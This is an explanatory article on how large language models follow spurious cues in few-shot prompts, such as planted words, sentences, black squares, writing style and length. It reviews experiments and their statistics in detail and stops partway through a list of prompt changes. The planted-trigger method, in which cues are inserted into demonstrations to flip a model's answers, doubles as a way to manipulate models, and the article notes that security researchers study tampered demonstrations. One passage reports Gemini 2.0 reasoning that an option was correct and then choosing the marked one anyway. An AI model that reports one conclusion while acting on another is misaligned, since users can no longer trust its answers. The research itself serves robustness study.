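# How large language models pick up shortcuts from the examples in a prompt

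## Learning from examples in a prompt, and what counts as a shortcut

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text before it. Its developers set its weights, the numbers inside it, by training it on an enormous amount of text. Once the model is trained, a user can often get it to do a new task by putting a few worked examples of the task in the prompt. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested it on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example added, and 71.2% with as many examples as the prompt could hold.

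But the examples always contain patterns other than the task itself. If every favourable review in a prompt happens to be short, the model may judge new reviews by their length. Developers still warn users about this. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models as recent as Claude Fable 5.1, recommends varied examples so that the model doesn't pick up "unintended patterns". Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* gives a similar warning about examples without clear instructions.

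Here is a small prompt of the kind in question:

```
Review: A gripping film with a superb cast.
Label: 1
Review: The soup was cold and the waiter rude.
Label: 0
Review: I could watch this movie every week.
Label: 1
Review: The pasta cost too much and tasted of nothing.
Label: 0
Review: The dumplings were the best I have ever eaten.
Label:
```

Each of the four reviews, together with its answer, is a demonstration. The dumpling review, which the model has to label, is the query. "1" and "0" are the label words, the strings that stand for the answer classes. "Positive" and "negative" would also work, and would reveal more about the task. The prompt is 4-shot because it has four demonstrations. It would be zero-shot if it had an instruction and no demonstrations.

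To get an answer, one feeds in the text up to the final "Label:" and compares the probabilities of the two label words as the next token. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, write the prediction in essentially this form:

$$\hat{y} = \underset{y \in \{0,1\}}{\arg\max}\; p_\theta\big(v(y) \mid D, x\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of demonstrations, $x$ the query, $v(y)$ the label word for class $y$, and $\theta$ the weights. If "1" gets a probability of 0.41 and "0" gets 0.37, the answer is 1, however the remaining 0.22 is distributed. (The probability of a label word with several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it.) The weights $\theta$ stay fixed. The demonstrations enter only as text to the right of the bar, and that text includes their wording, order and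 line breaks. Any of these can change the two probabilities, and nothing in the formula singles out sentiment as the part that matters.

### Why a handful of examples never fixes the task

At least five rules fit all four demonstrations in the prompt above, but they don't all give the same answer for the dumplings example. Most people will read the task as sentiment classification and answer 1.

| Rule | Answer for the dumpling review |
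|---|---|
| 1 if the review is favourable, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| 1 if it is about a film, 0 if it is about food | 0 |
| 0 if the first word is "The", otherwise 1 | 0 |
| 1 if it has fewer than eight words, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 take turns | 1 |

The same problem arises with any number of possible reviews. With $N$ reviews and two labels, there are $2^N$ possible rules for assigning labels, and $2^{N-k}$ of them are consistent with $k$ different demonstrations. For any review outside the demonstrations, exactly half of these consistent rules give 1 and half give 0. Adding demonstrations reduces the number of consistent rules but doesn't change this even split. So if all rules counted equally, the examples would provide no reason to prefer one answer for the query.

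A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*. Told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid, two learners could make different guesses about what else is valid without either being mistaken. One might guess "3,4 -> 5" because it continues along the number line, while the other might guess "3,4 -> 3" because it reuses a character from the original.

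Si and colleagues built prompts similar to the one above, with favourable film reviews under one label and unfavourable restaurant reviews under the other, and found that GPT-3 had a strong bias towards sentiment over topic. This bias helps when the intended task is to classify sentiment. As they point out, in-context learning can work only if the model's bias matches the task or something else in the prompt supplies the right bias.

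A model's leanings may come from its training text. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a task afresh from the prompt or recognises one that it saw in training. If recognition explains much of this learning, the leanings should follow what is common in ordinary text, where people often sort reviews by opinion and rarely by their first word. Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence for this in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*. They gave five small models lists of four words from a single category, such as birds or prime numbers, and measured how the earlier words shifted the model's internal representation of the last one. A single linear transformation, applied to the average of the four words and reused for every list, predicted the shifts in new lists to more than 80% of the attainable level across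 most layers. A more flexible method that could adapt to each list did no better. So the models seem to have general knowledge of which features usually matter when words appear together (that something is a bird, say, rather than that its second letter is a vowel). However, the categories were familiar, so the result may not extend to odd rules that someone makes up on the spot, and reordering the four words changed the shift a good deal.

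A model does not always settle on one rule early. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) corrupted the rule in one demonstration and examined how the model processed the prompt layer by layer. Both the correct rule and the wrong one were present in the intermediate layers, and confidence in an answer developed only in the late layers.

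### What makes a rule a shortcut

A cue is any feature of the prompt that correlates with an answer in the demonstrations but isn't part of the intended task. A shortcut is a rule that relies on a cue. It fits the demonstrations but fails when the cue no longer predicts the correct answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts for machine learning as a whole, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. The definition here narrows that one to the examples in a prompt.

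Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network could use shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules score equally well on new pictures made the same way, so testing on such pictures cannot show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the objects around, the network's accuracy dropped to chance because it had learned location.

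The same test works for prompts. One collects queries for which the cue and the intended task lead to different answers, called a counter-test set, and checks which answer the model gives. When the cue is topic, the set could include the dumpling review and a harsh review of a film.

A toy calculation shows how ordinary test items can hide a shortcut. Suppose a model follows the cue on a share $s$ of queries and applies the intended rule to the rest, getting a fraction $a$ of those right. On ordinary items, where the cue and the correct answer agree, its accuracy is $s + (1-s)a$. On a counter-test set, where they disagree, it is $(1-s)a$. With $a = 0.9$ and $s = 0.4$, the shortcut raises the ordinary score from 90% to 94%, while the model scores only 54% on the counter-test set. The gap between the two scores is exactly $s$. Real models won't divide their answers this neatly, but the direction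 of the effect is right.

The mix of classes in a counter-test set also matters. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted a cue in the demonstrations of one class and then put it only into test items of the other class. A model that gave the first class's answer too often would fail this test even if it ignored the cue. They also ran such items with cue-free demonstrations, which helps to rule out that explanation. Si and colleagues avoided the problem by balancing their set, so that the cue pointed to label 1 in half the items and label 0 in the other half.

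No test can determine which rule was intended. Geirhos and colleagues concede that this is "in the eye of the beholder". Someone who wants to separate film reviews from restaurant reviews could use the same four demonstrations and would call sentiment the shortcut. Hardly anyone will dispute that following a meaningless word that an experimenter inserted is an error, but following the topic of a review may be a fair reading of an ambiguous prompt.

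### Leanings a model brings and regularities it picks up

The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides shortcuts by origin. Instinctive shortcuts are preferences the model acquired in training. It may favour a common word whatever the query, or answer that Bill Gates is the founder of Microsoft when the passage only describes him visiting one of its buildings. The survey also reports a test of GPT-4, a 2023 model, on simple ciphers that move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 scored 50% or more on the three most common shifts and below 3% on all the others.

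Acquired shortcuts come from the demonstrations. If all the demonstrations that mention cities have negative labels and all those that mention countries have positive labels, the model may label the next review negative because it mentions a city. Changing the demonstrations removes the shortcut.

The distinction between instinctive and acquired shortcuts is useful but blurry, even in the survey's own classification. Some models tend to repeat the answer nearest the end of the prompt, which Song and colleagues class as instinctive. Some also tend to repeat the most frequent answer in the demonstrations, which the survey classes as acquired. Yet both tendencies need demonstrations to act on, and the survey cites the same work by Zhao and colleagues for both. More fundamentally, many regularities fit any short list of examples, so a model's prior leanings help determine which one it picks up.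 Song and colleagues accept that instinctive shortcuts can make acquired ones easier to form, and warn that experiments on acquired shortcuts may partly measure instinctive ones.

Reversing the cue can still separate the two to some extent. Suppose the reviews that begin with "The" now carry the label 1 instead of 0. If the model's answers to new reviews beginning with "The" also flip, the model learned the direction of the rule from the prompt. If they don't change, the model already had the preference before the prompt. The reversal can't explain why the model responds to the first word at all.

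### How this differs from a shortcut learned in training

Most earlier research on shortcuts concerned training, where the examples change the model's weights. A typical case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) supports another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) describes a small classifier that reached 89.4% accuracy on a standard dataset. When trained on the hypotheses alone, the same classifier still reached 61.6%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Since it had no premises to reason from, the wording of the hypotheses must contain clues to the answers. This proves that the data contained a shortcut, but not that the 89.4% classifier used it.

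Experimenters can also create the cue on purpose. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) filtered restaurant reviews until every favourable one mentioned the ambiance and no unfavourable one did. This left 4,038 reviews for training, and 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern formed the counter-test set. The logic is the same as with a prompt, but training puts the shortcut in the model's weights, so it stays with the model instead of lasting only as long as the prompt.

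The number of examples differs too, and this has the opposite effect. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with the labels and is present in each example with probability one half. The chance that it lines up perfectly with two labels across $k$ demonstrations, in either direction, is $2^{1-k}$. For four demonstrations that is 1 in 8, so about a dozen out of a hundred such features will match the labels perfectly by chance. For 16 demonstrations it is 1 in 32,768. Across 4,038 training reviews the chance is negligible, so a perfect cue there reflects something systematic in how people wrote or selected the data. A longer prompt doesn't remove a systematic cue, because the added examples follow the same pattern.

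Tang and colleagues found that models follow cues planted in a prompt even without any weight updates, and that larger models do so more. They believed theirs was the first study of shortcuts in this setting. Brown and colleagues had reasonably expected in-context learning to be safer than fine-tuning (further training on one task). They worried that a large model fine-tuned on a narrow set of examples absorbs its accidental correlations, and they thought few-shot prompts reduced that risk. Each example in a prompt also has a lot of influence. In experiments by Jiao and colleagues, one corrupted demonstration substantially lowered performance.

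Results about trained shortcuts don't automatically carry over to prompts, because fine-tuning and in-context learning have partly different biases. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared the two on 18 open models, using strings from artificial grammars that the models could not have seen before. The two methods ranked strings similarly when the model had only partly learned the grammar, but less similarly as it got better. In-context learning also depended on which symbols the grammar used, whereas fine-tuning was robust to this. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that in-context learning sometimes generalises better than fine-tuning on other invented material.

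### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

A model's earlier training also matters. A base model has only learned to predict text, and its one skill, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), is to "continue the pattern". An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow requests, often using human preferences between answers as the training signal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) did this with GPT-3. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) presents an open family of models that includes all three types.

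Much of the early evidence on shortcuts comes from base models such as GPT-2 and OPT. In *Position*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) criticize research on reasoning for drawing general conclusions from such models. They argue that a base model is trained to produce plausible continuations, and that a wrong answer can be plausible, since textbooks often print wrong answers to explain what is wrong with them. An error by a base model may therefore not be a failed attempt at the task.

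This point is weaker when a prompt contains several correct demonstrations, because the most plausible continuation is then another correct answer, and the only open question is which rule that answer will follow. It is a stronger reason not to assume that later models behave the same way. When Si and colleagues gave identical demonstrations to the original GPT-3 and an instruction-tuned version on sentence-pair tasks, the original tended to rely on surface features such as shared words, while the tuned version tended to rely on meaning.

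## Words, symbols and styles planted in the examples

The most direct way to test whether a model follows a cue is to plant one that is clearly unrelated to the task. Tang and colleagues did this in 2023, using cues such as a stray word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." A cue that an experimenter plants in the input text is called a trigger.

### How the experiment works

The experimenter begins by choosing a trigger and a target label, say the sentence "This is a shortcut." and the label "negative". She adds the sentence to the end of every demonstration with that label and leaves the other demonstrations alone. Then she takes a test review with the other label, adds the same sentence to it, and has the model classify it. With four demonstrations, the prompt could look like this:

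```
Review: The plot never gets going. This is a shortcut.
Sentiment: negative
Review: A warm and funny family film.
Sentiment: positive
Review: The lead actor is a delight.
Sentiment: positive
Review: Two hours I will never get back. This is a shortcut.
Sentiment: negative
Review: A clever thriller with a great ending. This is a shortcut.
Sentiment:
```

Most people would ignore the odd sentence and answer "positive". But labeling a review "negative" if it ends with that sentence, and "positive" otherwise, fits the four demonstrations as well as labeling by sentiment does. Under that rule, the thriller review is negative.

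Let $s$ be the trigger, $c$ the target label, and $e(x, s)$ the text $x$ with the trigger inserted. Each demonstration $(x_i, c)$ becomes $(e(x_i, s), c)$, and demonstrations with other labels stay the same. The model can then predict $c$ from either the meaning of the text or the trigger. The counter-test set consists of $e(x, s)$ for test inputs $x$ whose correct label is not $c$. The measure of harm is accuracy on ordinary test items with ordinary demonstrations minus accuracy on the counter-test set with triggered demonstrations.

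Tang and colleagues tested this on six base models. Two were GPT-2 models, which OpenAI released in 2019, and four were Meta's OPT models, with 1.3 to 13 billion weights. The inputs were film reviews from two datasets (SST2 and MR), product reviews (CR), and social media posts labelled offensive or not (OLID). They left out tasks such as natural language inference, on which in-context learning did poorly at the time. Accuracy varies a lot with the choice of demonstrations, so they tried their prompts on separate validation data, kept the ten best for each dataset and averaged the results. Each prompt had four demonstrations, with the trigger at the end of the text as in the example above.

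Here are the results for the larger GPT-2 model and the largest OPT model, as accuracy in per cent:

| Model and dataset | No trigger | Word planted | Sentence planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-large, SST2 | 63.32 | 12.20 | 15.24 |
| GPT2-large, MR | 63.46 | 22.01 | 10.73 |
| GPT2-large, CR | 60.04 | 51.48 | 10.39 |
| OPT-13B, SST2 | 96.03 | 75.40 | 62.31 |
| OPT-13B, MR | 91.61 | 76.04 | 60.46 |
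| OPT-13B, CR | 92.27 | 67.88 | 57.69 |
| OPT-13B, OLID | 80.13 | 64.96 | 47.95 |

A single planted word took GPT2-large from 63.46% to 22.01% on the MR film reviews. Someone tossing a coin would get about 50%, so the model was choosing the target label for most of these reviews. (OLID has no GPT-2 results because both GPT-2 models called every post offensive.)

The trigger sentence did more harm than the trigger word in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and dataset, and the drops were mostly bigger for bigger models. With the word as the trigger, OPT-2.7B lost only 0.82 points on SST2 and GPT2-base lost 0.21, although Tang and colleagues describe a significant drop for every model. It's unclear which word they used, since they give "water" when describing the set-up and "movie" when discussing the results. This matters a little, because "movie" appears in many positive and negative film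 reviews and would be a less reliable cue.

### Could something else explain the drop?

The drop could have causes other than a learned shortcut. The inserted text might make the demonstrations less useful for learning the task. It could also change how the test review reads. "This is a shortcut." sounds faintly disapproving, and a model might treat it as a complaint even if the sentence never appeared in the demonstrations.

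Tang and colleagues checked both possibilities by adding the trigger in only one of the two places. For OPT-13B on SST2 with the sentence as trigger, the four combinations come out as follows:

| | Ordinary test reviews | Test reviews with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 96.03% | a change of less than 4 points |
| Demonstrations with the sentence | 92.47% | 62.31% |

When only the demonstrations contained the trigger sentence, OPT-13B lost 3.56 points, so it could still learn the task from them. Across all models and the three review datasets, the changes in this check ranged from a loss of 4.92 points to a gain of 6.44. The largest gain slightly exceeds the 5% limit that Tang and colleagues report, but these changes are still far smaller than most of the drops in the main experiment. When only the test items contained the trigger, accuracy changed by less than 4%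 on every dataset, though they give no breakdown. Neither insertion does much damage alone, so the large drops come from having the trigger in both places. When they masked words one at a time, they also found that the trigger strongly influenced the model's answers.

A model that merely favours the target label also fails a counter-test set drawn from the other class, and neither check reveals this preference if the triggered demonstrations cause it. On ordinary reviews from both classes, the model would do worse on the positive ones and better on the negative ones, so its overall accuracy might hardly change.

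How much this could matter depends on the model's accuracy. With the sentence in its demonstrations, OPT-13B misclassified 7.53% of the ordinary SST2 reviews. If the two classes are about the same size, and every error was on a review from outside the target class, it misclassified about 15% of such reviews. Adding the sentence to those reviews raised the error rate to 37.69%, an increase of more than 20 percentage points even in this worst case.

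For GPT2-large on MR, with the word as trigger, the same calculation gives a worst case of 68% errors, compared with 78% on the counter-test set. The checks therefore can't rule out that a general lean towards the target label caused most of the drop. The fall from 63.46% to 22.01% is the most striking result of the study, but it's weaker evidence than OPT-13B's smaller falls. For GPT2-base, the check with ordinary reviews is nearly worthless, because the model scored about 50% on the film reviews to begin with, and a model that is guessing stays near 50% whichever label it prefers. A counter-test set with both classes, like the one Si and colleagues used, would have removed the uncertainty.

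### Kinds of trigger

Tang and colleagues then varied one feature of the set-up at a time. They compared common words such as "people", rare words such as "solipsism", strings of letters such as "pbx", and symbols such as "&". All four did roughly equal harm, although rare words were slightly worse for the OPT models and symbols were much worse for GPT2-base. A trigger apparently doesn't need to be meaningful or unusual.

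In another version, the cue was a style of writing, either Biblical or Shakespearean. The paper's example of Shakespearean style is "My lord, the queen would speak with you, and presently." The style is spread over the vocabulary and grammar of the whole text, so no single word identifies it. The models still used it, and their accuracy fell noticeably.

Tang and colleagues think that this kind of shortcut is the likeliest to occur in practice, and that seems right. Nobody adds "This is a shortcut." to half of their examples by accident. But someone who takes the favourable examples from a magazine and the unfavourable ones from a web forum has planted a style cue without meaning to. (Security researchers study the hostile version of the problem, in which somebody tampers with the demonstrations on purpose.)

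The evidence on style is harder to interpret than the evidence on inserted words. Rewriting a review in the style of Shakespeare changes nearly all of its text, and some of the opinion may be lost. The check with ordinary test reviews has detailed figures only for the inserted word and sentence, not for style. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports that editing the input text of some demonstrations can lower accuracy even when every label is still correct and the task, the possible answers and the order of the examples stay the same. This happens because the edited examples no longer resemble the queries, and the model infers a different context for its decision. So part of the drop with Biblical or Shakespearean text might not come from a link between style and label.

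### Where the trigger stands, and how often

The trigger did the most harm at the end of the text and the least when its position varied at random from one text to the next. Tang and colleagues conclude that models attend more to a trigger in a fixed position and give more weight to text near the end of the prompt. A trigger at the end of a review may also do more harm because it comes immediately before the label in each triggered demonstration, and again just before the model has to answer.

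Accuracy fell further as the trigger word was repeated more often in a text, in tests that inserted it once, twice, four times or eight times.

The effect generally weakened, however, as the number of SST2 demonstrations in the prompt rose from two to four, six and eight. The drop was largest with two demonstrations for three of the OPT models and with four for OPT-13B. This may be because a longer prompt gives the model more examples of sentiment to learn from. But it also contains more demonstrations with the trigger, so it isn't obvious that the model should favor sentiment over the trigger.

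The strangest result is that, in prompts with eight demonstrations, a trigger in just one did more harm than a trigger in all four with the target label. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the model's remarkable ability to spot potential shortcuts, which would explain why one triggered demonstration is enough, but not why one is worse than four. If each triggered demonstration strengthened the link between the trigger and the label, four should do at least as much harm as one. And when only one has the trigger, some other rule, presumably sentiment, must still account for the other three with the same label.

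Several explanations are possible:

- A sentence that occurs in only one demonstration picks it out as the closest match to the query, and the model may copy its label. Once the sentence is in four demonstrations, it may look more like boilerplate.
- The effect may depend on which demonstration had the trigger. If it was the last, the trigger had help from the model's preference for material near the end.
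- It may be noise, since this is one comparison on a small set of prompts.

Testing the single triggered demonstration in each of the eight positions would help distinguish these explanations. The experiment that varied the number of demonstrations gives some support to the copying explanation. A two-shot prompt with one example of each class also has only one triggered demonstration, and this was the most harmful prompt length for most of the OPT models. Still, it would be unwise to rely heavily on this result until someone repeats it.

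Length is a subtler cue than a planted word, and it behaves differently. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, used the longest examples of one class and the shortest of the other as demonstrations, normally 16 in total, without inserting anything into the text. They also ran the test with the lengths reversed. The five main models came from different families and had between 2.7 and 8 billion weights, the newest being Llama 3 with 8 billion. Schoch and Ji sorted the test items into six groups by length and measured accuracy for each class in each group.

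The models picked up length as a cue. When a class had short demonstrations, they were more accurate on its short test items than on its long ones, and the reverse held for the class with long demonstrations. A general bias towards one label couldn't easily produce this pattern, because it would affect items of every length. On one set of sentence pairs, Llama 3 picked up the cue even though the classes differed by only about three words in average length.

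When the cue was length, though, adding demonstrations usually made the bias worse, the opposite of what happened with planted sentences. Schoch and Ji tried between 2 and 32 demonstrations and found that the bias generally appeared at around eight and then tended to grow. The likely reason is that length is a much less conspicuous cue. Any two reviews differ in length, so it takes a number of demonstrations before a pattern stands out from the ordinary variation, whereas a sentence that doesn't belong in a review stands out the first time. If that is right, whether a longer prompt protects against shortcuts depends on whether the model picks up the cue at once or only over several examples.

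### Better templates and better examples

Tang and colleagues found the shortcut effect about as strong in all four prompt templates they tried, which suggests that clumsy prompts don't cause it. The templates differed in how they introduced the text and the answer ("Review" and "Sentiment", or "Input" and "Prediction") and in the label words ("positive" and "negative", or "good" and "bad"). One had no answer heading and ended each text with "It was good" or "It was bad".

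They also sorted their sets of demonstrations into good, medium and bad by their accuracy on validation data. The good sets gave no protection against shortcuts. This isn't surprising, because a search for the most accurate prompt on ordinary data can't penalise a rule that fails only when a trigger appears in the wrong place. So a common way of improving a prompt, trying many examples and keeping those that score best, doesn't help with this problem.

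### Marking the answer itself

In all these experiments the trigger points to a class, but a trigger can also point to a piece of text. In slot filling, the model must copy a particular item from a sentence, such as the departure date from a flight enquiry or the director's name from a question about a film. Tang and colleagues put "##" on both sides of the correct item in the demonstrations. A demonstration might be "the 1994 film by ## Quentin Tarantino ## with John Travolta", with the answer "Quentin Tarantino".

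The test items for the film questions put the signs around the name of an actor instead, as in "the shark film by Steven Spielberg with ## Roy Scheider ##". A model that has learned to pick out the director should answer "Steven Spielberg", while one that has learned to copy whatever is between the signs will answer "Roy Scheider". In the flight enquiries, the signs went around a randomly chosen word. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the right item exactly.

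Accuracy fell for every model on both datasets and with both reported kinds of marker, but mostly by less than in classification. GPT2-large did worst, with accuracy falling from 76.88% to 32.48% on the film questions with one of the markers. The OPT models lost between 1.32 and 15.60 points. Tang and colleagues suggest that the effect is weaker because the marked item can be anywhere in the sentence, and their other experiments had shown that triggers in varying positions do less harm.

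The task may also be less vulnerable because a model that copies text from a sentence has many possible wrong answers, whereas a classifier with two labels has only one. But exact matching makes the drop in accuracy an imperfect measure of shortcut use. The answer "## Steven Spielberg" is marked wrong even though it names the right director. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model follows the marker, which would require measuring how often it gives the marked name.

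### Tests on later models

GPT-2 and OPT are now very old, and there seems to be no direct rerun of these experiments on models from 2025 or 2026. Some later studies of shortcuts sound similar but test something different. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), for instance, includes GPT-4 and other chat models, but its demonstrations were chosen at random, so they contain no planted cue.

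The closest thing to a replication is an experiment with multiple-choice questions in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025). Each prompt began with several easy questions and their answers, with a black square next to every correct option. Each prompt ended with a harder question from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions on many subjects. This question had a black square next to an option that might be wrong. Chua and Evans tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025, all of which reasoned step by step before answering.

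When the square was next to an option that the model wouldn't otherwise have chosen, DeepSeek R1 switched to that option on 12.9% of questions, the lowest rate, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 43.5%, the highest. GPT-4o switched on 15.2% and Grok 2 on 25.7%. For comparison, putting the harmless phrase "Please answer this question:" in front of a question changed the answer only 1% to 4% of the time. These models were among the best available at the time and had a chance to think before answering, so following a planted symbol is not limited to small, old base models.

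An earlier study had used black squares and may have been in the models' training data, so Chua and Evans repeated the test with white squares. The switching rates ranged from 8.2% to 22.0% and were lower than with black squares for nine of the ten models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell by about half. The effect therefore doesn't require a familiar symbol, but its size varies quite a lot with the symbol chosen, so a single percentage for how often a model follows planted cues wouldn't mean much.

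It is less clear how much of this the models learned from the demonstrations. A square next to one option looks like a mark on an exam paper, and a model might follow it without having seen any examples. Tang and colleagues' test, which used ordinary demonstrations and test items that contain the trigger, would settle this, and the neutral phrase is no substitute for it.

After a run of questions in which the square always marks the right answer, it's reasonable to suspect that the square means something. In one case, the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 worked out that a different option was correct but chose the marked one anyway, on the grounds that the examples suggested the user wanted it to. It had identified both rules and followed the wrong one, which is a different kind of failure from calling a good film bad because of the word "water".

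*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested the same cue on two small instruction-tuned models from 2024, which had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. On questions the models got right without the cue, a square next to a wrong option made Gemma 2 (2 billion weights) choose it 44.0% of the time and Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) 28.4% of the time.

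The figure for Llama is unreliable. Both models often answered all the example questions again before the real one, so a program that reads the first line of the output takes the answer to the wrong question. Gupta and colleagues let the models write longer outputs and looked for the answer to the final question, but some of Llama's lists of answers stopped before reaching it. Llama's rate falls to 6.5% if every list is counted as no answer, and rises to 53.9% if the lists that stop too early are left out. Anyone who reruns the older experiments on chat models faces the same problem. A base model given a prompt like the one with the thriller will write the next label, while a chat model may start by labelling the first review.

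## When two rules explain the examples equally well

Real data seldom contain a planted sentence, but they often contain a competing feature that someone could care about, such as the topic of a review. Si and colleagues developed a way to measure which of two such features a model favours.

Their demonstrations are underspecified, meaning that two or more rules explain them equally well. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be two rules that each take a text and return 0 or 1. They agree on every demonstration and disagree on every test item:

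$$h_1(x) = h_2(x) = y \;\text{ for all } (x,y) \in D_{\text{demo}}, \qquad h_1(x) \neq h_2(x) \;\text{ for all } x \in D_{\text{test}}$$

In the prompt with film and restaurant reviews, $h_1$ is sentiment (1 for a favourable review) and $h_2$ is topic (1 for a film). The test items are favourable restaurant reviews and unfavourable film reviews. An answer of 1 for a favourable restaurant review sides with sentiment, and an answer of 0 sides with topic. (The Hindsight Neglect task has the same structure, with demonstrations in which the good bets are also the ones that paid off.)

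The h-accuracy of a rule $h$ is the share of test items on which the model's answer $f(x)$ matches it:

$$h\text{-accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{test}}} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)]$$

Every answer matches exactly one of the two rules, so the two h-accuracies add up to 1. Here is how four imaginary models would score on four favourable restaurant reviews and four unfavourable film reviews:

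| What the model does | Answers for restaurants | Answers for films | Accuracy on sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows sentiment | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 |
| Follows topic | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.0 |
| Follows each rule half the time | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 |
| Always answers 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 |

A score of 0.5 means the model has no net preference for either feature, but only because the test set is balanced. With six restaurant reviews and two film reviews, a model that always answers 1 would score 0.75 and seem to favour sentiment. Even with a balanced set, a score of 0.5 could come from a model that switches between the rules or from one that ignores the text.

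### What GPT-3 preferred

Si and colleagues used 16 demonstrations per prompt, eight labeled 0 and eight labeled 1, in random order. They averaged the results over three sets of demonstrations, tested 1,200 items, and corrected for any general tendency to give one label. They ran the experiment in January 2023 on two versions of GPT-3, the base model davinci and the instruction-tuned model text-davinci-002.

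In the four tasks, the models had to judge the sentiment of a review, whether an online comment was toxic, whether a premise supports a hypothesis (entailment), and whether the answer to a question about a passage is yes or no. Each task had several competing features. The table gives the percentage of test items on which each model followed the intended task. On the rest, it followed the competing feature.

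| Intended task | Competing feature | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Exclamation mark or full stop at the end | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| Sentiment | Length | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| Sentiment | Words in capitals | 92.0 | 98.4 |
| Sentiment | Film or restaurant | 56.1 | 92.4 |
| Entailment | Genre of the text | 11.5 | 65.9 |
| Entailment | Word overlap | 30.5 | 60.8 |
| Entailment | Length of the hypothesis | 47.7 | 72.7 |
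| Entailment | Negation in the hypothesis | 58.1 | 65.3 |
| Yes/no answer | Word overlap | 41.1 | 71.3 |
| Yes/no answer | Length of the passage | 37.8 | 74.6 |
| Toxicity | Religion mentioned | 51.4 | 42.0 |

Both versions overwhelmingly followed sentiment rather than punctuation or length. The instruction-tuned model also strongly favored sentiment over topic, but the base model followed the two nearly equally often.

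Si and colleagues describe the base model as preferring shallow features on the sentence-pair tasks, which fits its results with word overlap. But its overall preference for competing features over entailment comes mostly from genre (whether the text is from a government document or another source, such as fiction), which isn't shallow in the way word overlap is. With genre excluded, the base model followed the competing feature on about 55% of the entailment items, which is only a slight preference.

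It's also hard to tell a preference from a lack of ability. A model that can spot shared words but can't judge entailment will follow shared words, whichever rule it would otherwise favour. The two rules conflict on every test item, so h-accuracy can't separate these cases.

Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, tested models on ordinary items, where both rules give the right answer, as well as on items where the rules conflict. One task was turning statements into questions. In simple sentences, moving the main auxiliary verb to the front gives the same result as moving the first auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "The dogs that have eaten haven't slept." The correct question begins with "Haven't", but a model that moves the first auxiliary begins with "Have". Eight of the ten models did well on the ordinary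 items, so they had learned the task in some form. Their accuracy on the conflicting items varied widely, which shows that some had picked up the rule about word position.

Mueller and colleagues also cast some doubt on the idea that instruction tuning explains the difference between the two GPT-3 versions. They gave models eight standard entailment examples (not deliberately ambiguous ones) and tested them on pairs in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. These are the results without written reasoning, as accuracy in per cent:

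| Model | Entailment is correct | Entailment is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 (no instruction tuning) | 92 | 81 |
| text-davinci-002 (instruction-tuned from it) | 72 | 91 |
| PaLM (no instruction tuning) | 98 | 60 |
| Flan-PaLM (instruction-tuned from it) | 100 | 39 |

A model that relies on shared words should do well where entailment is correct (the middle column) and badly where it is wrong (the last column). Code-davinci-002 already resisted this shortcut fairly well without instruction tuning. Text-davinci-002 did better than code-davinci-002 where entailment is wrong but worse where it is correct, so tuning may just have made it answer "no" more often. Instruction tuning made PaLM rely on shared words more. Text-davinci-002 was also pretrained on different data from the original davinci, including a lot of code, so tuning may not be the only reason for its better preferences.

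### How far a prompt can shift the preference

Si and colleagues then tried to steer both models towards one feature or the other, with four separate changes to the prompt. If the intended feature is the length of a review, the changes look like this:

- **Label words:** "short" and "long" replace 1 and 0.
- **Instruction:** the prompt begins by asking whether the review is longer than 40 words.
- **Explanation:** each demonstration includes a sentence such as "The review is shorter than 40 words. Therefore, the answer is 1."
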